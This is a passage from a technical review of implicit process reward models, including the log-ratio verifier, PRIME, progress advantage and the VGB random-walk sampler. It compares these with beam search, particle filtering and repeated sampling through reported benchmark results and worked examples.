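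| Log-ratio, cross-entropy | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| Log-ratio, NCA | 49.4% | 35.6% |
| Log-ratio, DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |

Single solutions from the three models were right 39.1% of the time on average. Choosing among solutions with the untrained Llama model's probabilities already raises this to 45.8%, so much of the improvement needs no reward training. KTO does no better than the untrained model, despite the paper's claim that all four losses outperform the baselines. DPO beats the untrained model by 4.6 points. Cross-entropy leads Math-Shepherd's method by only 0.6 points and falls behind it when choosing among 16 or 64 solutions from Llama-3.1-70B, the strongest of the three models.

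The clearer advantage is that collecting data and training with cross-entropy took about 1/39 of the computation that Math-Shepherd's method needed. At inference time, the log-ratio requires running two models, although leaving out the reference model did little harm in the DPO experiments.

The identity concerns the model's learned reward, and the last column shows that this reward can differ from true correctness. The trained model is by construction the best policy for its learned reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If that reward matched correctness, the model would favor correct solutions and solve more problems than the reference model. Instead, DPO training lowered its accuracy from 45.2% to 25.8%. About three quarters of its answers are wrong, yet their average log-ratio score is still zero or more, as it is for any model's own samples.

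The learned reward therefore works well enough to rank other models' solutions, but it scores the trained model's own solutions too highly. *From r to Q* reports similar behavior in a search for probable responses from DPO-trained summarizers, where GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the dataset's own. Keeping five candidates during the search raised the share that GPT-4 preferred by 10 to 15%, but keeping more lowered that share and made the summaries much longer.

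Such mistakes can badly distort step scores, because an exponential average gives most weight to the highest rewards. Suppose every completion from a prefix is wrong, but the learned reward rates one in 1,000 as correct. With β = 0.1, the prefix scores 0.31 instead of 0, while an ordinary average would give 0.001.

The parameterization also limits the verifier's confidence. If the reference model solves a problem 22% of the time, training can make correct solutions at most 1/0.22 = 4.5 times as probable on average. With β = 0.05, their average score is then at most 0.076, which corresponds to a predicted 52% chance of being correct. A prediction of 90% would require a solution to become about e^44 times as probable. Training can do this for a few sampled solutions, because each is extremely improbable to begin with, but not for correct solutions in general.

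*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyzes how training on one response changes the score of another. In its simplified setting, which trains only the output layer, how much training on one token changes another's score depends on which tokens they are, as well as on the model's internal representation of the text before them. Training on a correct step may therefore do little to raise the score of a step with the same meaning in unfamiliar wording.

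### Updating the verifier during reinforcement learning

Because the verifier needs only outcome labels to train, it can keep learning from the solutions that reinforcement learning already produces. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) builds its method, PRIME, around this continued training.

PRIME starts with three copies of a fine-tuned model: the policy, the verifier and the reference model. In each iteration, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program grades the answers. PRIME discards problems that are too easy or too hard. It then scores every token of the remaining solutions, updates the verifier with cross-entropy on the same outcomes, and finally updates the policy.

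Without discounting, the credit for token t in a solution is

$$A_t=\sum_{i\ge t}(r_i-\bar r)+(R-\bar R)$$

where rᵢ is the log-ratio reward of token i, R is the outcome reward, and the bars mark averages over the other solutions to the problem. The average token reward is subtracted at every token. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes, PRIME does not divide by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does.

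The rewards from token t onwards add up to the verifier's score for the whole solution minus its running total before t. That running total is a baseline, so on average PRIME's token rewards train the policy in the same direction as a single extra reward at the end, equal to the verifier's score. However, subtracting the average reward at every token also makes the total depend on length. If that average is −0.001, the subtraction adds 0.5 to the total for every 500 extra tokens.

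Unless discounting gives nearby tokens more credit, any advantage over outcome rewards must then come from this extra reward, the effect on length, or less noisy updates. This reading fits the team's finding that the verifier worked better as a source of rewards than as a value function, a role in which it would mainly reduce noise.

The exponential average is still taken under the reference model, which stays fixed by default. Online updates train the verifier on the current policy's solutions but don't make its running total an ordinary value of the current policy. By contrast, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trains on preferences between agents' trajectories and uses the previous version of the policy as the reference. It also states that PRIME applies only to binary outcomes, although PRIME's reward for code is the fraction of tests passed, and cross-entropy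 works with fractional labels.

### Results with PRIME

The main experiment trained a model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math and coding problems. The comparison method, RLOO, uses the same kind of baseline but only outcome rewards.

| Method | Updates | AMC | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 30.1% | 66.2% | 29.8% | 28.8% |
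| Outcome rewards only | 240 | 47.0% | 73.2% | 35.4% | 38.1% |
| PRIME | 240 | 50.6% | 78.2% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| PRIME | 592 | 57.8% | 79.2% | 42.1% | 43.8% |

After the same number of updates, PRIME's average score across seven benchmarks was 2.9 points higher than that of outcome rewards. PRIME scored higher on six benchmarks and tied on AIME 2024. The paper gives the outcome-reward average as 36.9%, which would make the lead 4.1 points, but the seven scores it lists for outcome rewards average 38.1%.

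Cui and colleagues also report a 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency and a 6.9% improvement, both taken from training-reward curves rather than test accuracy. The table has no outcome-only result at 592 updates, so it doesn't show whether the lead lasts.

The paper's comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct provides little evidence about step rewards. The claim that PRIME used 10% of the data is roughly right for fine-tuning, where PRIME used 230,000 examples and Qwen used 2.5 million. For reinforcement learning, Cui and colleagues sampled four solutions for each of 150,000 problems, while Qwen used 32 for each of 66,000, so PRIME used about 28% as many solutions.

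In two ablations of the verifier's training, a verifier that started from the fine-tuned model and learned online did best. Starting from a verifier trained beforehand on extra rollouts gave worse results, and keeping that verifier fixed also hurt performance. The PRIME paper concludes that online updating is essential. The fine-tuned model may be the better starting point because a verifier copied from the policy learns to judge solutions only from those the policy writes itself.

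PRIME also improved REINFORCE, GRPO and PPO, according to the team. This suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on one way of computing credit.

### Reading scores from released models

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores the actions of tool-calling agents without training a verifier. Developers often release both a base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning. The paper uses the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities as the score and calls it the progress advantage.

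Oh and colleagues prove that even when tools make the next state partly random, the log-ratio still equals the advantage for the best policy under the penalized objective. However, the scores no longer add up to the outcome minus the starting value, because they leave out luck. If a web search returns an unusually useful page, the chance of success rises but the search's score does not. Leaving out luck is desirable for judging a decision but not for predicting whether the task will succeed.

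For four agent benchmarks, the team sampled eight attempts per task and kept the highest-scoring one. The table compares the success rate of the selected attempts with that of the model's single most likely attempt and the average of all eight.

| Benchmark | Gemma4-4B: most likely / average / chosen | Qwen3.5-9B: most likely / average / chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling (BFCLv4) | 19.0% / 17.5% / 19.0% | 42.5% / 38.5% / 42.5% |
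| Online shopping (WebShop) | 32.0% / 41.6% / 45.0% | 21.0% / 26.4% / 42.0% |
| General tasks (AgentDojo) | 48.5% / 38.8% / 43.3% | 94.8% / 89.0% / 91.8% |
| Airline service (τ²-bench) | 34.0% / 34.5% / 48.0% | 60.0% / 64.8% / 72.0% |

The chosen attempt always beat the average one, and on the four benchmarks combined, the method was 5 to 6 points ahead of the best competing scorer. But on two of the four, the most likely attempt did at least as well without any selection. The team also picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, which favors the method. It reports that one fixed choice still beat the baselines.

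The progress advantage had mixed results in predicting success, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. On the 50 airline tasks, its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.87 for four agents, and it beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted as a judge, for three of them. On 114 retail tasks, its AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.72, while the judge's was 0.85 to 0.90 for three agents and about the same as the progress advantage's for the fourth, Olmo3-7B.

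All this assumes that a released model is nearly optimal for the reward that matters. Oh and colleagues concede that this is hard to test without the developers' training records. The identity can't support the assumption, because *From r to Q* shows that any language model is optimal for some reward. If post-training also taught a model to be polite, polite phrases will earn a positive score whether or not they help to change a flight. If the reference is a base model, the scores also reflect any supervised fine-tuning done before reinforcement learning.

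For training methods that clip updates instead of penalizing distance from the reference model, the team proves that clipping keeps the policy close to the reference model, assuming every probability stays within the clipping range of the reference model's. But PPO-style clipping compares each update with a recent version of the policy, so the policy can drift much further from the reference model over many updates. Staying close to the reference model also doesn't make a policy optimal.

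Oh and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to measure how much using the wrong reference model lowers the success rate. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two puzzle games and chose among 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. In Sokoban, where each move has only one possible result, they chose a successful attempt every time when they used the true reference model. When they used the base model instead, their success rate was only 4.1 percentage points above random choice. Using a reference that averaged the parameters of the base and final models closed about 60% of the gap between the base model and the true reference.

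In FrozenLake, where the intended move succeeds only 80% of the time, all three references gave similar gains and stayed far below perfect selection. A score that leaves out the effect of chance should do worse in such a game.

### How well the scores locate errors

A verifier can choose good solutions by judging each one as a whole, so success at this is only indirect evidence that its step scores are right. Yuan and colleagues did not compare the step scores with human-marked errors. They continued training the DPO verifier on Math-Shepherd's step labels, which left its average accuracy in choosing solutions almost unchanged, at 50.1% compared with 50.4%. They warn that noisy labels or the choice of algorithm could explain this, so the result doesn't show that the verifier had already learned what it could from step labels.

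*From r to Q* gives an early example of using token scores to locate errors. In a Reddit post, someone who asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 is offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The team changed a correct summary of the post to say $250,000 and a management position, and the DPO-trained model's token scores singled out both changes. This is one selected example, and its errors contradict text in the model's context, which makes them easier to find than a false step in a proof.

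Oh and colleagues ran the most direct test, using Who & When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, each labeled with its decisive error. They predicted that the error was at the step with the lowest progress advantage. On runs from hand-built agent systems, this was about as accurate as AgenTracer, a model trained for the task, though the task was difficult for every method.

Who & When is easier than ProcessBench in one respect. Every run contains an error, so a scorer only has to find the worst step and never has to decide whether a run contains an error at all. Log-ratios have no obvious threshold for that decision. A correct step scores about zero if both models nearly always write it, and it can score below zero if training made its wording less common.

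## Guiding generation with an imperfect value estimate

Besides ranking solutions and locating mistakes, an exact value function would let a model that usually fails write only correct answers, in one pass and without further training. But learned values are inexact, and some ways of using them let small errors grow with the length of the solution.

### Sampling with exact values

Suppose a sampler draws each next step with the base policy's probability times the ratio of the value after the step to the value before it:

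$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{V^{\pi}(s\text{ followed by }a)}{V^{\pi}(s)}$$

These probabilities sum to 1 because V(s) is the average of the values after the next step. For a whole solution y with prefixes s₀, …, s_T, they multiply to

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_{t-1})\,\frac{V^{\pi}(s_t)}{V^{\pi}(s_{t-1})}=\pi(y)\,\frac{R(y)}{V^{\pi}(s_0)}$$

The intermediate values cancel, as they do when advantages are added up. If the outcome reward is 0 or 1, the right-hand side is the base policy's probability of writing y, given that its solution is correct. Wrong solutions never appear, and correct ones keep the relative frequencies they had under the base policy.

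We can check this on a small tree that starts at the line 5x = 2(3x − 7) in the fraction problem and adds one more choice after the expansion. After the correct expansion, the base policy takes a direct route with probability 0.75 and a longer one otherwise. After the slip, it checks its work with probability 0.10. The invented success rates in the table give the same values as before, 0.40 after the correct expansion and 0.04 after the slip.

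| Path | Base policy's probability | Chance of success | Share of right solutions | Guided sampler's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, direct route | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.1875/0.22 = 0.852 | 0.909 × 0.9375 = 0.852 |
| Correct, longer route | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.0125/0.22 = 0.057 | 0.909 × 0.0625 = 0.057 |
| Slip, then a check | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0.0200/0.22 = 0.091 | 0.091 × 1 = 0.091 |
| Slip, no check | 0.450 | 0 | 0 | 0.091 × 0 = 0 |

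The last two columns agree. Sampling whole solutions and discarding the wrong ones would give the same distribution, but would take 4.5 attempts on average.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, note that if exp(R/β) replaces R, the same sampler produces the policy that maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Reinforcement learning would have to train a model to reach that policy.

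They also show that beam search can do worse than this sampler even with exact values. In a version of their example with 20 binary tokens, a solution that starts with 0 earns 1 only if its last ten tokens are all 0, while a solution that starts with 1 always earns 1/512. The value is 1/1,024 after a first 0 and 1/512 after a first 1, so a beam of up to 512 partial solutions drops every prefix that starts with 0, and the search earns only 1/512. The sampler earns 1 a third of the time. The example depends on graded rewards, because if answers are only right or wrong, a beam search that considers every next step can't fail with exact values. A prefix with a positive value always has a next step with a positive value.

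### How small errors grow with length

Another example uses strings of the letters a, b and c. The base policy writes each letter with probability 1/3, and a string succeeds if it contains no c. At 30 letters, sampling whole strings until one succeeds takes about 190,000 attempts on average, while the guided sampler succeeds every time.

Now suppose the value estimate is exact except that it is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is an a. The sampler then writes a with probability 1.1/2.1 = 0.524 instead of 0.5. It still never writes a c, so every string succeeds, but it samples strings from the wrong distribution. The total variation distance from the correct distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of strings, is about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. If the estimate is too high by a fraction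 ε, the distance grows at least in proportion to ε√H, where H is the length, until it levels off near its maximum.

The errors compound because the sampler has to rescale its probabilities at every step. Write V̂ for the estimate and V̄(s) for the average of V̂ over the base policy's next steps from s. The sampler then writes the solution y with probability

$$\pi(y)\,\frac{\hat V(s_T)}{\bar V(s_0)}\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{\hat V(s_t)}{\bar V(s_t)}$$

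Each factor in the product is 1 when the values are exact. When the values are learned, the factor for each prefix is slightly above or below 1, and a long solution has many prefixes.

Rohatgi and colleagues call an estimate consistent if it is the exact value function of some other reward. With a consistent estimate, all the factors are 1 again, and the error no longer grows with length. A value computed from the ratio of two language models' probabilities, as in PRIME, is always consistent. They suggest this is why such values seem to guide generation better than values from a separately trained verifier.

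Reweighting finished solutions also keeps the error from growing with solution length. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) weights each solution by its verifier score raised to a power α. If every score is within 10% of the ideal one and α = 1, the relative weight of two solutions is off by at most a factor of 1.21, whatever their length. A larger α amplifies the verifier's errors. This approach still requires the base policy to write some correct solutions without guidance.

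An estimate can also fail by lagging behind. In a third example, the base policy writes 0 and 1 equally often, and each 1 multiplies a string's target weight by e, so the ideal sampler writes 1 with probability 0.73. The estimate at each prefix is the true value of the prefix one token earlier. It is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86, but it gives both candidates for the next token the same score, so the guided sampler behaves exactly like the base policy. One token later, the estimate shows whether the last choice was good, but a sampler that only moves forward can't revise that choice.

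### A random walk that can step back

VGB, the algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, can undo its last step. It treats generation as a random walk on the tree of prefixes. From a prefix s, it chooses among these moves in proportion to their weights:

$$\text{back one step: } \hat V(s)\qquad\qquad \text{forward with step } a:\ \pi(a\mid s)\,\hat V(s\text{ followed by }a)$$

VGB generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 to turn approximate counts of a problem's solutions into random samples of them. The analysis covers a version of VGB whose walk stays where it is half the time.

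We can see why stepping back helps by giving each link between a prefix and its extension a weight equal to the base policy's probability π of writing the extended prefix, times the extended prefix's estimated value V̂. The walk chooses each link with probability proportional to its weight, so in the long run it visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished solution y has only one link, with weight π(y)V̂(y). If V̂(y) is the true outcome reward, the walk visits finished solutions in exactly the right proportions, and errors in the intermediate estimates affect only how long it takes to settle.

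Suppose the estimated value of the slip in the fraction problem is 0.20 instead of 0.04, and the next move finishes the solution. With true rewards at the end, step-by-step sampling takes the slip a third of the time, so a third of its right answers contain a repaired slip, compared with 9% of the base policy's right answers. VGB also takes the slip on a third of its first moves, but stepping back from there has weight 0.20 and finishing correctly has weight 0.04, so it steps back 83% of the time. After the correct expansion, both weights are 0.40. In the long run, VGB visits right answers with and without a repaired slip in the ratio 0.02 to 0.20, so the share with a repaired slip is 9%, the same as for the base policy.

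The guarantee assumes that true outcome rewards are available and that at every unfinished prefix the estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. Apart from logarithmic factors, the walk then needs about

$$H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4\log(1/\delta)$$

moves to bring the distribution of finished solutions within a total variation distance δ of the target. The walk may stop at an unfinished prefix, so it may have to run on the order of H times, which raises the total to about H³. A known modification reduces this to H². Step-by-step sampling needs only about H moves but has no such guarantee.

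Step verifiers may not meet this assumption, because the usual training losses keep the difference between score and value small on average but don't keep their ratio close to 1. A score of 0.01 for a prefix with a value of 0.001 is off by only 0.009 but wrong by a factor of ten. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a small difference is not enough. If only one string of 40 bits is correct, an estimate of zero for every prefix up to the halfway point is off by less than one in a million, yet it leaves about a million first halves to try. A small average ratio error over the base policy's prefixes is not enough either, since the large errors may fall on rare prefixes that most correct solutions pass through.

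A second theorem assumes the ratios are accurate only on average over right solutions, and it doesn't require true outcome rewards. It guarantees only that VGB rarely makes a right solution much less likely than it should be, and the number of moves grows with H⁵. For 32 tokens, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, "much less likely" means 61,440 times less likely, so the theorem is mainly useful for showing how the number of moves grows with length.

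### Tests of VGB on short texts

The implementation stops at the first finished solution the walk reaches. This is faster, but the team acknowledges that it can bias the result. In the fraction example with the overrated slip, 14% of the answers would contain a repaired slip. The correct share is 9%, and step-by-step sampling gives 33%.

On the strings of a, b and c, with trained value functions, VGB stayed closer to the target distribution than step-by-step sampling at lengths from 5 to 10, and the gap grew with length. In another synthetic task, the value was hard to learn just before the end of each block of four or five bits and easy to learn one bit later, which is a more natural form of the lagging estimate. Except at the earliest training checkpoints, VGB found successful strings in less time than step-by-step sampling, and this gap also grew with length.

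The most detailed results come from the Dyck grammar, whose strings are properly nested brackets. The team trained a small language model mostly on square brackets, then asked it to complete a string that began with 16 round ones. They sampled 3,000 completions with each method, without access to true rewards. One baseline, block best-of-N, samples several candidate continuations and keeps the one with the highest value. This is close to a beam search that keeps a single partial solution, though they didn't run beam search itself. Block rejection sampling picks a candidate with probability proportional to its value.

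| Method | Average steps | Accuracy | Distinct right completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Step-by-step sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Block best-of-N, 8 candidates of 1 token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Block best-of-N, 32 candidates of 8 tokens | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| Block rejection sampling, 32 candidates of 8 tokens | 544 | 69.3% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

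Block best-of-N was the most accurate but kept producing the same few completions. VGB was nearly as accurate and much more varied, but it took 23 times as many steps as step-by-step sampling. If a program could check the answers, VGB would be a poor choice for someone who needs just one right answer, because repeating step-by-step sampling until it succeeded would take only about 29 steps. The momentum version of VGB, which reverses direction less often, took a fifth as many steps as VGB.

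With true rewards and 12 different opening strings, the team compared where each method placed opening brackets with their placement in the target distribution. VGB had a smaller error than step-by-step sampling for all 12 strings, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39. The momentum version did about as well as step-by-step sampling, so its speed seems to come with some loss of accuracy in the distribution. Sampling from the base policy until it succeeded, which gives the right distribution by definition, took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB. The reduction is modest because these problems are short and the base policy succeeds fairly often.

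The evidence is weaker for Python test cases written by Qwen2.5-0.5B. VGB's error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for step-by-step sampling, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods were about equal in the types of object they used and in the share of distinct test cases.

### Search that loses to repeated sampling

In mathematics, the aim is usually to find one right answer rather than to sample faithfully from the right answers. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested whether learned scores still help a search as its budget grows, in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. Two of the three had developed OVM, the value model trained on final answers.

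Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to write solutions. For each model, they trained an OVM and a step verifier that learned from the Math-Shepherd labels. Beam search kept between 1 and 32 partial solutions and sampled eight candidates for each at every step. Repeated sampling produced the same number of finished solutions without a verifier. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

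With a single solution, search was well ahead of repeated sampling, by more than 20 points on GSM8K with the step verifier. By 16 solutions, search had fallen behind on GSM8K, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook OVM-guided search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of finished solutions favors search, which generates roughly eight times as much text to produce them.

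The table shows how much search added to the coverage of DeepSeekMath on MATH, in percentage points. In the last two rows, the training data left out the level tested.

| Difficulty | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
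| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search lost the most on harder and unfamiliar problems, where people would most want to use it. The step verifier's larger losses may be partly due to the noisy and missing labels that Yu and colleagues found in its Math-Shepherd data.

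Repeated sampling keeps improving because its attempts are independent. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of 32 attempts succeeds 97% of the time. But if a search discards every promising prefix on 20% of the problems, it can solve at most the other 80%, however many solutions it completes.

In an analysis of where OVM-guided search failed, a prefix counted as valid if at least one of several rollouts from it succeeded (4 rollouts on GSM8K, 16 on MATH). In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had generated a valid prefix at some step and then discarded all the valid ones. This usually happened when few of the candidates were valid. Generating more candidates made a valid one more likely, but the verifier became only slightly better at keeping it.

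These percentages probably overstate the share of failures that the verifier causes. A valid prefix in this sense may have only a small chance of success, so discarding it for better ones is not always a mistake. A good value function could also lose coverage by keeping many similar prefixes that fail together.

Sampling prefixes, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, kept at least one valid prefix more often than taking the highest-scoring ones. The improvement on MATH rose from 2.8 points at temperature 0.1 to 6.1 at temperature 10. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a temperature of 10 makes the best candidate at most 11% more likely to be chosen than the worst, so almost ignoring the verifier worked better than following its ranking. These gains were measured only at individual selection steps, not in final coverage.

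The results also don't show that search is worse at producing a single final answer. In the earlier OVM experiments, search at its best beam sizes matched or beat plain ranking. Coverage is the right measure when something else, such as a proof checker, can check every solution. Yu and colleagues didn't test larger verifiers or more training data, which might delay the point where search falls behind.

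### Particle filtering and longer reasoning

Particle filtering makes random choices among partial solutions without stepping back. It extends each of N partial solutions by one step, weights each by its estimated value after the step divided by the value before, and draws N new ones in proportion to the weights. Good partial solutions get copied, and poor ones tend to disappear. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that its total variation distance from the target is at most

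$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\,C\,(D+1)}{N}}$$

where C is the largest factor by which one step can raise the true value, and D measures the error in the estimates. It is enough for the estimates to be accurate on average. The partial solutions can also run in parallel, so the waiting time grows with H, while VGB's grows with at least H².

Because particle filtering copies partial solutions, it can need on the order of √H of them for solutions of length H, even when the values are exact. Step-by-step sampling in that case samples exactly with only one. If the estimates can be wrong by up to a constant factor, the number of partial solutions needed by any method that selects them without looking ahead grows without limit as solutions get longer.

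The team also tested particle filtering on mathematics, using a small Qwen2.5 model and Qwen's 7-billion-parameter step verifier. With 32 partial solutions and 100 trials per problem, it was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of MATH-500 problems, and the results on AIME were similar. But when the team made the verifier's scores more extreme or less extreme on ten of the MATH-500 problems, accuracy was often higher when the measured error was larger. They suspect that extreme scores remove more wrong partial solutions but also remove some kinds of right ones. Losing those right ones distorts the distribution but doesn't matter to someone who needs only one right answer, so a theory about matching a distribution can't fully explain the accuracy of search.

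Other work extends VGB beyond ordinary text generation. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts it to models that can fill in tokens in any order, and still assumes that every intermediate value is accurate to within a constant factor. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts it to continuous data. In a two-dimensional test, larger verifier errors slowed the method but left its final accuracy about the same, while the distribution from particle filtering remained distorted.

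None of these experiments tests VGB on long reasoning. In its original tests, VGB generated at most 50 tokens. If it needed H² moves, a solution of 10,000 tokens would take about 100 million. Treating blocks of 500 tokens as steps reduces this to about 400 moves, but each move requires generating one or more whole blocks, and good blocks may be much rarer than good tokens.

*KARL* (2026) uses a simpler search for agents that write queries, summarize what they find and then answer. At each step, it chooses between two candidates using a value model built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained on the outcomes of the agent's own attempts. To use more computation, KARL repeats the whole search and combines the results, still comparing only two candidates at a time. Because a bad choice in one search doesn't affect the others, the method should be less prone to the failures that Yu and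 colleagues found in wide beams.

*Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (2026) uses guided search during training to produce solutions for the policy to learn from. The value model stays fixed while the policy improves, so its scores can become outdated, and the method's approximate guarantee weakens as the value error grows. The paper proposes training the two models together, and suggests that the value model could be retrained when it gets worse at ranking candidates.
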